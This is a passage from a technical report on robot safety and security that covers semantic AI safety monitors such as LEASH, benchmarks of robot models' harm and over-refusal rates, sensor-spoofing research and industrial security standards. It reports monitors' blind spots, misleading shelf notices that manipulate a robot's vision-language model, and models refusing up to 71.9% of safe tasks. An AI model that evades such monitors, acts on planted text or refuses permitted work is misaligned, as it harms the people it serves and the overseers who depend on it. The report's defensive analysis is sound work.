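| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

The improvement over the previous Gemini model, which was only a few months old, is large. But these are the developer's own figures, and 93% is far too low for a safety function. If half of the remaining errors were missed people and someone came near the robot ten times an hour, the model would miss a person about every three hours, which is far too often for even the lowest performance level.

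*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes stopping for people as a key requirement of collaborative safety standards and says the new model is better at it. However, the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work. The *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, which covers an earlier model that ran on the robot itself, recommended both a reasoning model for semantic safety and dedicated low-level controllers for collisions and force. Google DeepMind thus treats semantic judgement as an addition to a conventional monitor.

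### RoboRisk and the cost of caution

Researchers outside the large AI companies have found much higher error rates. RoboRisk, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, has 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical robot arm. The tasks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, plans around hazards, reacts to surprises, resists manipulation and remembers earlier dangers. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated and is later told to hand it to somebody.

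Between 9.06% and 76.92% of runs ended in harm across six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Harm is defined broadly enough to include carrying a knife over a person's hand, even if the knife never falls. That definition is reasonable for a safety test, but it means the figures are not injury rates.

The same researchers built a semantic monitor, LEASH, which checks the robot's camera images before the robot accepts a task, before each action, and before irreversible operations such as pouring. A separate AI model gives each proposal a safety score, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a threshold. LEASH reduced harm for all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical robot. However, there were only 13 physical tasks. At one run per task, zero observed harm is still consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 23% (95% confidence, by the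 rule of three).

Speed limits what such a monitor can do. When the researchers used a general-purpose model for the checks, each check took about 20 seconds. A task needed at least ten checks, which added more than three minutes, so the researchers switched to faster models that only output a score. LEASH is also less independent than a Simplex monitor, because its planner and checks all follow the same written safety policy. If the policy omits a hazard, they may all miss it.

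Semantic monitors can also be too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models choose between proceeding, refusing, asking a question and adding precautions, and in longer tasks also between recovering by themselves and calling a person. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the whole decision right in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of longer ones. In the single-image tasks, it wrongly proceeded in only 4.6% of cases that called for caution, but held back in 49.2% of cases where it could safely have proceeded. Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on safety examples. In the longer tasks, neither proceeded when it should have held back, but both hesitated in 71.9% of the harmless cases.

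The *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* used 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, for example because they were ambiguous or asked for something that wasn't there. The best model held back on only 39.0% of them, and with ambiguous objects the models usually picked a plausible one without asking. But more caution does not always mean better judgement, since a robot could avoid missing any hazards by refusing every instruction. A standard for semantic monitors would therefore have to report missed hazards and needless refusals separately, because a single score could hide either problem.

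### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

LEASH and ASIMOV deal with judgements that conventional sensors cannot make. Nvidia has gone further by using AI for the most basic protective task, detecting people. It launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*). Halos combines the IGX Thor robot computer, an operating system and designs for safety applications. Agility, the maker of Digit 5, was the first customer.

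One of the designs uses cameras mounted around a worksite instead of on the robot. Nvidia describes how it works in four steps:

1. An AI model detects people and vehicles in the camera images and tracks their position and speed.
2. A second program checks whether the model's input is still trustworthy, for example whether steam covers a lens or the light has changed beyond what the model saw in training.
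3. A third program combines the reports from several cameras and discards any that arrive too late.
4. Simple decision logic on a separate safety processor stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily switches off its onboard protection.

This resembles Simplex in that simple logic on isolated hardware makes the final decision. But that logic relies on a learned model to detect people, so its decisions are only as good as the model's detections. The second step helps when an image is unusual, but the model could still miss a kneeling worker in a clear image.

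Switching off the onboard protection is the most consequential step. Nvidia's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, its sensors mistake walls and cargo for obstacles and keep stopping it. The system mutes those sensors when cameras detect nobody in the loading area and reactivates them when a worker enters. This would solve the excessive stopping, but it goes beyond the compromise under which AI may add stops and never cancel one. While the sensors are muted, a worker the cameras miss has no other automatic protection in this design, so the camera system has to meet the full reliability requirement itself. The designer must also make sure that a late warning isn't lost in the third step. If messages stop arriving on time, the forklift's own sensors should come back on.

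Nvidia's announcement mixes its own claims with outside assessments:

| Item | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety processor in IGX Thor | "SIL 3 capable" in Nvidia's description, which does not give a finished robot SIL 3 |
| Development processes for cars and robots | Nvidia reports that the German testing bodies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland confirmed compliance |
| Halos operating system | Nvidia describes it as certified to automotive standards; robot makers had early access |
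| Trailer-loading example | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept, which is not a certificate for a working system |
| Agility's detection of people | Under inspection by Nvidia's laboratory, with final outside certification still to come |
| Higher throughput with more reliable protection | Nvidia's claim, without figures |

None of these amounts to a certificate for an AI model that detects people. Nvidia's inspection laboratory is accredited, but it belongs to the company that sells the platform. Its inspection report goes to an outside certification body, which makes the final decision and can build on the earlier assessments. Reusing them saves time, but an error in a shared component could end up in many robots. Nvidia also says it convenes the work on IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440. Companies often help write the standards for their own products, and few others have as much experience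 with safety software for AI. The outside certifier is therefore the main independent check on whether the camera model is allowed to switch off a forklift's sensors.

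## Sensor data and commands that must be true and recent

Even a simple, proven monitor can approve a dangerous command if the data it receives is wrong. Information security requires data to be unaltered, but a moving machine's data must also be recent and match the physical world. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner measures a person 3 m away, and the gap between them is closing at 2 m/s. If the reading takes 200 ms to reach the brakes, the person is by then only 2.6 m away. The message may be unaltered and carry a valid signature, yet the distance it gives is wrong by 0.4 m. A recent, unaltered reading can also be false, for example if a reflection makes the scanner report an occupied aisle as empty.

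Factory networks have long had methods for detecting altered and late messages. Checking whether a reading is true is much harder.

### IEC 61784-3 and its eight transmission errors

IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2024), covers safety messages, such as a command to stop, sent over industrial networks. Its protocols treat the network as a "black channel" that may lose, delay or garble any message. Only the devices at each end check for these errors, so the cables, switches and radio links between them can be ordinary.

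The protocols combine several defences. A sequence number counts the messages, and a time stamp records when the sender produced each one. A watchdog timer triggers a safe reaction if no valid new message arrives in time. A connection identifier shows which two devices a message belongs to. A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates. The table matches the standard's eight errors to these defences, mostly following the OPC Foundation's *5.3 Safety measures*, which describes one such protocol.

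| Error | Example in the warehouse | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Radio noise turns "1 m" into "9 m" | Checksum |
| Repetition | An old "aisle clear" message arrives again | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Wrong order | "Clear" arrives after "person", though the scanner sent it first | Sequence number |
| Loss | "Person" never arrives | Sequence number, watchdog |
| Delay | "Person" arrives half a second late | Watchdog with acknowledgement, time stamp |
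| Insertion | An extra message appears in the scanner's stream | Sequence number |
| Masquerade | An ordinary status message looks like a safety message | Sequence number, connection identifier, checksum |
| Wrong address | Robot 12 receives a message for robot 7 | Connection identifier |

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how one widely used protocol combines them. Both devices keep their own sequence count and include it in the checksum instead of transmitting it, so a message with the wrong number fails the checksum test. The protocol contributes less than one dangerous failure per billion hours, under 1% of what SIL 3 allows for the whole safety function. After a communication error, the receiver normally gets zeros in place of the real values, which switches the machine off, and a person usually has to confirm before it restarts. Where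 switching off is not the only safe state, the protocol can signal the device to enter a different one, an option a balancing robot would need.

IEC 61784-3 illustrates how a watchdog alone can miss a delay that grows slowly. Suppose the scanner sends a message every 10 ms, and each takes 1 ms longer to arrive than the last. The robot receives a new message every 11 ms, in the right order, so a 20 ms watchdog never runs out. After 200 messages, or a little over two seconds, the data is 200 ms old. The robot can detect the delay by requesting each reading and timing the answer.

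The same checks can work inside a robot. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for robots that run motor control and AI programs on one chip. Each message between the two sides carries a checksum, a sequence number and a time stamp. The robot discards a corrupted message and tries again, but stops if the corruption persists. It restricts its operation when data is late and stops if the delay continues. If messages stop completely, a separate safety component can cut power to the motors or apply the brakes. Yen and colleagues measured the system's timing but have not yet injected faults to test how many it detects.

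### Why a checksum does not stop an attacker

Random noise that changes "1 m" to "9 m" will almost never also produce the matching checksum, but an attacker who makes the same change can calculate a new checksum because the formula is public. IEC 61784-3 contains no security requirements and refers to IEC 62443 for them.

A message authentication code (MAC) works like a checksum with a secret key, so someone without the key cannot produce a valid code for an altered message. The wireless emergency stop in *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) uses a checksum against random errors and a MAC against manipulation. The MAC must also cover the sequence number or time stamp. Otherwise an attacker could record a genuine "aisle clear" message and replay it when somebody is in the aisle.

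Encryption can invalidate the calculation of how likely an error is to go undetected. *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain* (2022) explains that this calculation usually assumes that noise flips each bit independently. With some kinds of encryption, a single flipped bit garbles many others when the receiver decrypts the message. A protocol that has to work with encryption should therefore still detect errors when each bit has a 50% chance of being wrong.

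Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, measured how such protection affects delay and capacity. They sent safety messages from a wireless sensor through a gateway to a controller, using the security levels of prEN 50742, a draft European standard on protecting machines' safety functions from corruption. On the wireless link to the gateway, a MAC raised the average delay from 1.50 to 1.86 ms. A machine moving at 2 m/s travels less than a millimetre in the extra 0.36 ms. The effect on capacity was greater, because the additional bytes take up transmission time. A radio channel that could serve eight ordinary devices served four with safety checks and only two with a MAC as well.

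The choice of network between the gateway and the controller affected delay more than the security did. The table gives the delays over 10,000 cycles at the highest security level tested.

| Network | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance closed at 2 m/s in the longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4.1 ms | 9.8 ms | 2 cm |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5.5 ms | 76.8 ms | 15 cm |
| Private 5G | 30.9 ms | 59.4 ms | 12 cm |

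Wi-Fi was much faster than 5G on average but had the longest single delay, and a watchdog has to allow for the longest delay. Beuster and colleagues ran their tests in an office with other Wi-Fi networks nearby and have not yet tested with heavy traffic or many devices.

Security can add more delay in a robot's own software. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) found that the security extensions of ROS 2, a common system for passing messages between a robot's programs, increased the average delay by 55%. Still, authenticating every reading is feasible for live data. According to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), the power grid standard IEC 62351-6 already specifies a message authentication code (MAC) on each frame of live measurements, and the receiver immediately discards any frame that fails the check.

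### False signals that reach the sensor

A message authentication code protects a reading only after the sensor has produced it. An attacker who uses light or radio waves to make the sensor produce a false reading doesn't need the key, because the sensor attaches a valid code to that reading.

Many robots work out their position by matching each lidar scan with earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used a laser to make a lidar register walls that did not exist, which shifted the calculated position. In simulations based on recorded drives, they placed the laser at 100 points along each of three routes and tested three positioning programs. They counted an attack as successful if the error reached 3 m. The attack succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for an older attack method.

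Nagata and colleagues also tried the attack indoors with a real laser and lidar, and nearly 100% of runs succeeded. However, each set of 100 runs repeated the calculation on the same recording, so the success rate does not show how often a new physical attack would work. The attacker also has to know the route and the type of lidar, and newer lidars that vary the timing of their pulses may resist the attack. Errors much smaller than 3 m can still be dangerous. The researchers cite an analysis in which 0.29 m was enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road.

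Mirrors can deceive a lidar without any electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers drove a car towards an array of mirrors at 8 km/h. With six mirrors, the lidar registered a dense cluster of points about the size and shape of a vehicle. A person was driving, so the trials tested only what the lidar detected, not how an automated car would have reacted. Polished steel doors in a warehouse could produce similar reflections by accident.

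Outdoor robots and vehicles also rely on satellite positioning signals, which an attacker can imitate with a radio transmitter. A sudden jump of 50 m is easy to notice, so a careful attacker moves the position gradually. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) trained a model to track the mismatch between the satellite position and the vehicle's own motion sensors over time. On two of three sets of real driving data, it scored 0.95 and 0.98 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed attacks, where 1 is perfect. In one set, it detected both attacks within four readings of their start, though two attacks are a very small sample.

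Altering an object can make a camera system misidentify it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their image classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Commercial systems have proved harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that published attacks worked every time against some functions of some products, but much less often overall. One likely reason is that many products keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, so hiding it in a few frames has no effect. This could also make a false sign more dangerous, because the car may remember it after a brief sighting.

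These success rates mostly describe attacks on one component. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against systems that combine several sensors. The others may be less dangerous to a complete vehicle than their success rates suggest, but nobody can tell by how much without testing them against such systems.

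### Comparing sensors and checking the physics

Most of these attacks deceive one kind of sensor, so a robot can check that sensor's readings against those of another kind. Feng and colleagues give the example of a camera indicating a sudden change in speed while the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation directly, register none. A monitor can flag the mismatch, reject the suspect data and switch the robot to a safe fallback.

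Nagata and colleagues built a similar defence against their own attack. It compares the lidar's position estimate with readings from motion sensors and navigates by those sensors alone while the two disagree. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the deception. Because small errors in the motion sensors add up, a robot can rely on them alone only during a short attack.

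Any such comparison needs a tolerance, because sensors never agree exactly, even when nobody has tampered with them. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets it at the largest difference observed between satellite positioning and the car's own sensors. An attacker can stay below this tolerance by adding small errors over time. Suppose a robot compares how far it has moved each second and tolerates a difference of 10 cm. A false signal that adds 5 cm every second never triggers an alarm, but after a minute the robot's calculated position is wrong by 3 m. Adding up the differences over time would reveal the drift, though normal sensor errors also add up.

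*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a false satellite track that fits both the vehicle's real movements and the road network can pass the filters that combine sensor data. It recommends also comparing manoeuvres, for example by checking whether the camera shows a turn when the satellite track contains one.

Comparison fails in other ways too:

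- Two sensors can share a weakness. A camera and a lidar can both misread a mirror, and one researcher-designed object deceived both at once.
- The software may trust one sensor too much. Zhang and colleagues describe lidar attacks that dominated the combined result, and satellite attacks timed for moments when the car relied on its other sensors least.
- Two sensors that disagree do not show which one is wrong. A third can break the tie if it fails independently.
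- More sensors cause more false alarms. If two sensors each cause one needless stop every 10 hours and either can stop the robot, it stops needlessly about every 5 hours.

Physical plausibility checks compare a reading with what is physically possible. A person cannot move 3 m in a tenth of a second, and a solid object should block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it. These checks can reveal a crude fake, but they can also reject a real object. A worker who steps out from behind a shelf appears suddenly, so a filter that deletes objects that appear suddenly would delete that worker. Under a safer rule, a doubtful reading can slow or stop the robot but can never cause it to disregard a person in its path.

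*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that perception software rarely passes the uncertainty in its readings on to planning and control, so a robot may act at full speed on a poor reading. The protective distance formula already includes a term, Z_d, for uncertainty in the person's position. If a dusty lens raises Z_d from 0.1 to 0.5 m, the robot should stay 0.4 m farther from the person.

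Checking one sensor against another is harder with VLAs, which Zhang and colleagues' review does not cover. A VLA may have no separate output, such as "person at 2 m", that can be checked against another sensor, so an independent monitor has to make the comparison.

### Clocks that make old data look new

An inaccurate clock can make old data look recent. If the camera's clock is 200 ms ahead of the robot's, an image that is 250 ms old appears to be 50 ms old and passes a 100 ms limit. Feng and colleagues describe how electromagnetic interference or tampering with a chip's clock connection could have a similar effect. The VLA would then plan a movement by treating images, lidar scans and joint positions from different moments as simultaneous. They do not measure how often this would cause a dangerous movement.

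Devices usually synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages and assuming that these take equally long in both directions. An attacker who delays the messages in one direction by 100 ms shifts the clock by 50 ms without altering their contents, so a message authentication code (MAC) does not detect the attack. If a device takes its time from satellites, a false signal can change its clock as well as its calculated position.

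A robot can limit how far any one message may adjust its clock, and it can compare several clocks. These measures catch sudden jumps better than slow drift. For the most urgent data, the robot can avoid comparing clocks by sending a request and timing the answer on its own clock. If the answer arrives after 40 ms, a reading taken after the request arrived is at most 40 ms old, but the check fails if the sensor sends a stored image. Requests also add delay. In Beuster and colleagues' test, the safety protocol's exchange of requests and answers added about 12 ms on the 5G network.

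### From a laser pulse to a collision

Feng and colleagues trace how a false laser pulse leads to an emergency stop. The table applies this sequence to the warehouse robot, using their four layers.

| Step | Layer | What happens | Result of the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical interaction | A laser pulse makes the scanner register an object 1 m ahead | A scanner with varied pulse timing might reject it |
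| 2 | System and middleware | The driver software passes on the reading | Checksum, MAC, sequence number and time stamp are all correct |
| 3 | Algorithm and decision | The robot treats the reading as an obstacle and orders an emergency stop | The camera shows an empty aisle |
| 4 | Physical interaction | The robot brakes from 1.0 m/s within 0.15 m | The monitor allows it, because braking is normally safe |

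Suppose a forklift is following 4 m behind the robot at 3 m/s. If its surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, the forklift travels 4.5 m in that time and hits the robot before slowing down. The scanner could not distinguish a false pulse from a real one, but every other component worked as designed.

The camera in step 3 could reveal the deception, but a learned model is allowed only to add stops, so it should not cancel this one. The best places to break the chain are therefore at step 1, with a scanner that resists false pulses, or after step 4, by keeping forklifts further back. The disagreement between camera and scanner can still alert staff before the same thing happens again.

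### What ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 5259 would need to specify

The vocabulary for the ISO/IEC 27001 family defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which is broad enough to cover whether data match the physical world. In practice, the standard's controls mostly protect information from unauthorised changes. One control requires synchronised clocks, mainly so that investigators can compare logs from different systems. No control sets a maximum age for a sensor reading, although a company can add such a limit after its own risk assessment.

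The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its quality model includes both accuracy and how current the data is. But a company can inspect a training dataset for weeks and correct it before use, whereas a robot has milliseconds to decide whether to trust a scan. (Deliberately poisoned training data is a separate problem.)

As with response times, the limits depend on the machine. ISO/IEC 5259 could define how to measure the quality of a live data stream, ISO/IEC 27001 could require companies to set and monitor limits, and the standards for each kind of machine could supply the values for those limits. The examples below are illustrative.

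| Property | What to specify | Example for the robot's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Longest time between measurement and use | 100 ms |
| Clock error | Largest difference between the sensor's clock and the robot's | 5 ms |
| Continuity | How many messages in a row may be missing | 2 |
| Origin | Which device may send the data, and how the robot verifies it | A MAC on every message, with a key unique to the scanner |
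| Accuracy | Measurement error, and the conditions in which it holds | 5 cm, in an aisle without mirrors |
| Agreement | Which independent sensor to compare, over what period and with what tolerance | Movement from wheel sensors, within 10 cm over one second and 30 cm over a minute |
| Reaction | What the robot does if any limit fails | Slow down if the sensors disagree, stop if the data is too old |

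The first two limits allow an error of 0.21 m at 2 m/s, and the scanner's inaccuracy adds 0.05 m, so the protective distance has to include 0.26 m. An inspector could test the limits by delaying the scanner's messages by 150 ms, unplugging its cable, and holding a mirror in front of it, checking each time whether the robot reacts as its manufacturer specified.

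## Preventing intrusion into machines that can injure people

A message authentication code protects a scanner's reading only while the key stays secret. Someone who breaks into the robot's computer can use the key, raise the speed limit or mute the scanner, and every message will still pass its checks. Some of the routine measures an office security team uses to keep intruders out could hurt people in the warehouse.

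### When the usual response to a breach is dangerous

An office team that suspects a break-in locks the account, restarts the computer or disconnects it from the network. The cost is usually some lost working time. With a machine, each step can be hazardous:

- An account that locks after five wrong passwords also shuts out a supervisor who mistypes in an emergency. An intruder could enter wrong passwords on purpose to keep staff out.
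- A restart removes control from an arm in mid-lift, and a humanoid may fall over.
- Disconnecting a robot cuts off the intruder, but also any wireless stop button and any warnings from cameras on the walls.

NIST therefore adapts its office controls for operational technology, the computers that control physical processes. Where operators must stay logged on, a company can record failed logins and raise an alarm instead of locking the account. It can keep lockouts for accounts that continuous operation does not need, such as an administrator's. Where operators may need to respond immediately in an emergency, the company can lock the room instead of the screen. NIST also calls for a way to cut off remote access to every such system, provided that doing so does not disturb the machinery.

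*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other federal bodies, covers zero trust, a stricter approach in which every user and device is checked repeatedly, even inside the network. The guidance still calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a thorough record. It warns that isolating equipment can itself cause a safety incident, so security staff and operators should agree beforehand on what can keep running in isolation and for how long.

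The right response also depends on what the intruder has reached. CISA suggests that a company may stop operations if the intruder is in the safety network, because a financial loss is better than an injury, but may keep operating if the problem is confined to a disconnected engineering workstation. The warehouse operator would be justified in stopping the fleet if an intruder reached the robots' safety controllers, but not if a virus infected only a technician's disconnected laptop.

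### Zones, conduits and the seven requirements of IEC 62443

The main international standards for preventing such intrusion are the IEC 62443 series, which the IEC develops with the International Society of Automation. According to the IEC, different parts apply to the company that owns the equipment, the firms that install and maintain it, and the suppliers of components. The series began in industrial automation, and the energy sector has adopted it too.

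Engineers first divide the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. The warehouse could have four zones: the scanner, safety controller and brakes; the VLA's computer and the cameras; the fleet server; and the office network. The conduit between the first two zones might carry status reports out of the first zone and nothing into it, so that an intruder in the VLA's computer cannot change the speed limit.

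This separation also helps the runtime monitor. The monitor already treats the VLA as unreliable, so it can limit a hijacked VLA the same way it limits a mistaken one, as long as the intruder cannot reach the monitor or falsify its data.

Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level (SL), which describes the attacker it should withstand. The definitions below follow *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016); the examples are illustrative.

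| Level | Protects against | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or accidental violations | A technician connects to the wrong robot |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation | A former employee tries an old password |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and motivation, by people who know industrial control systems | Criminals study the robot model in order to extort money from its owner |
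| SL 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation, by people with the same specialist knowledge | A state-backed group prepares sabotage |

A zone can need strong protection in one respect and little in another, so engineers set a level for each of seven "foundational requirements". For the zone with the scanner and brakes, they might choose:

| Requirement | What it means here | Target |
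|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Only known people and devices can connect | 3 |
| Use control | A technician can read the speed limit but not change it | 3 |
| System integrity | Nobody can alter the safety program unnoticed | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read the scanner's distances | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | Only approved messages enter the zone | 3 |
| Timely response to events | Staff learn of an intrusion quickly | 2 |
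| Resource availability | A flood of messages cannot block a stop | 3 |

The result is a list of seven numbers, (3, 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 3). Braband counts 16,384 possible combinations. A white paper by ISAGCA, an industry alliance for automation security, distinguishes this target level from the level a product can reach and the level the finished installation achieves. A scanner capable of SL 3 achieves much less if the installer leaves the factory password in place. Equipment too old to meet a requirement can stay in use with a compensating measure, such as a gateway that checks every message before the old device receives it.

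The scheme fits a VLA less well because conduits normally carry network traffic, while a VLA also takes in words and images from its surroundings. A misleading notice on a shelf can reach it without passing through a firewall. Ma and colleagues point out that manipulating a robot's environment bypasses digital defences altogether. A company could treat the camera as a conduit from an untrusted zone and limit what the VLA may do in response to what it reads there.

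### Why a security level does not convert into a SIL

A SIL limits how often a function may fail dangerously and an SL describes an attacker, so a SIL 3 function does not automatically need SL 3, even though both scales run from 1 to 4.

Suppose 1,000 robots each have a stop function at the limit for performance level d, which is one dangerous failure per million hours. One robot in the fleet loses its stop function about every 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two robots lose theirs in the same hour about once every 228 years. An attacker who finds a flaw that all the robots share could disable all 1,000 stop functions within an hour. A second, identical safety channel barely helps against this attack because it has the same flaw.

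An attacker can also choose when the danger occurs, by switching off a protection and then creating the hazard it guards against. A random failure, by contrast, injures someone only if a person happens to need the protection before anyone notices the fault. The Trisis malware, discovered in 2017, was built to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant.

The chance of an attack also changes over time. It can rise overnight when someone publishes a way to break into a robot, even if the robot itself has not changed. Thomas (2017), in *"Security Risk" and Probability*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, writes that the chance of an attack depends on whether a vulnerability exists and on the attacker's motivation and capability. He knows of no system that withstood a systematic attack, so he advises assuming that vulnerabilities exist unless there is strong proof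 otherwise.

A better argument for matching the scales is that careful development, which a SIL requires, also removes many security flaws. In *IEC TR 63069*, a message to the same list, Ladkin (2019) explains that the numerical criteria of a SIL apply to random failures. For design failures, which include security flaws, each SIL instead requires a certain rigour in development. However, a functional safety review mostly checks that the software meets its specification, while an attacker looks for inputs that the specification does not cover.

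The two scales may rank equipment in different orders. A stop button wired directly to the motor power can need a high performance level but little network security, since it has no network connection. The fleet server may perform no safety function and still need SL 3, because whoever controls it can send orders to every robot.

A 2015 draft of IEC 62443's part on risk assessment illustrates the problem with calculating a security level (SL) as if it were a reduction in risk. Its example formula multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, divided the product by a tolerable risk of 4, subtracted 0.25, rounded down and capped the result at 4. A "likely" event with "minor" impact scored 4 × 2 = 8 and needed SL 1, while a "possible" event with "moderate" impact scored 3 × 3 = 9 and needed SL 2. Braband objects that multiplying these numbers is meaningless because they are only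 ranks, and nobody has shown that "likely" is twice as probable as "unlikely". The formula also produces only one of the seven numbers the standard requires.

Braband proposes keeping the risk matrix but dropping the arithmetic. Engineers would start every safety system at SL 1 on all seven requirements and look for scenarios that remain unacceptable. They would then raise the level only for the requirements that would help, and check all the scenarios again. This takes longer than using a formula, but it requires engineers to state which weakness they are fixing.

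### The flaws in Unitree's robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in the wireless setup feature of robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaws let an attacker take complete control of the robot's computer and affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The researchers warned that one compromised robot could automatically take over others within range. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

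Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May. They report that it stopped replying in July and that they then decided to publish. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them "in the near future". In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of a robot security company, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks.

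The attacker would have to be nearby. ZHAW, a Swiss university that bought a humanoid for research, describes the danger as a hacker in the same room. This requirement offers less protection to a robot that walks among the public than to one in a locked laboratory. Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire were testing a Go2.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, a Spanish government institute's record of one of the flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 7.3 out of 10, or "high". The scoring system measures effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability but has no separate measure for injury, so the same flaw could score the same in a robot vacuum cleaner and a humanoid. An owner deciding how urgently to act needs to know both the score and what harm the machine can do to a person.

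### The rules for cars

UN Regulation No. 155, which WP.29 adopted in 2020, makes a carmaker's handling of cybersecurity a condition of selling its cars. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cybersecurity management system, which must cover development, production and the period after sale. It must then show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks and dealt with them. It also has to watch for attacks on vehicles already on the road and report to the authority at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has covered all newly registered cars since July 2024.

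The regulation leaves the method open, and manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Its core is a threat analysis and risk assessment. For a car's steering, it could run as follows:

1. Engineers identify what needs protection, here the steering commands, and the damage if it fails: the car swerves at speed.
2. They rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. The safety impact is severe.
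3. They trace the paths an attacker could take, for example through the car's mobile connection.
4. They rate how feasible each path is. One method considers the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.
5. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

Feasibility here is a judgement about the effort an attack requires rather than a failure rate, since an attack is not like a component wearing out. Engineers also have reason to repeat the analysis, because if somebody publishes a tool that does the difficult part, the attack requires less expertise and the risk value can rise.

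The Unitree case suggests that it would help to place the same duties on robot makers, particularly an audit of whether the company can receive and act on a warning. But a robotics start-up may have sold only 40 machines, so it can't spread the cost of a security department the way a car maker can over a million cars. The EU's rules require less outside approval for robots than for cars.

### European law for machines and what ISO 10218 adds

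The EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and adds explicit protection against corruption (unwanted changes to software, data or signals). Under section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of interventions in its software, legitimate or not. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation.

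For the warehouse robot, this means plugging a tablet into the service port must not make the arm move unexpectedly, and the speed limit needs protection against careless technicians as well as intruders. The law does not define which attacks are foreseeable, but after the Unitree disclosure, a manufacturer could hardly call an attack through a wireless setup feature unforeseeable. The draft standard prEN 50742 is meant to turn the corruption clauses into technical requirements.

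The Cyber Resilience Act is broader, covering most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It protects information even when nobody could get hurt. For example, it covers the warehouse's camera footage, although a thief who copies that footage may break no machinery safety rule. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, deliver products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most manufacturers can assess their own products for compliance. Cars under EU type approval are exempt because they have their own rules.

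| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including protection against corruption |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: the remaining duties |

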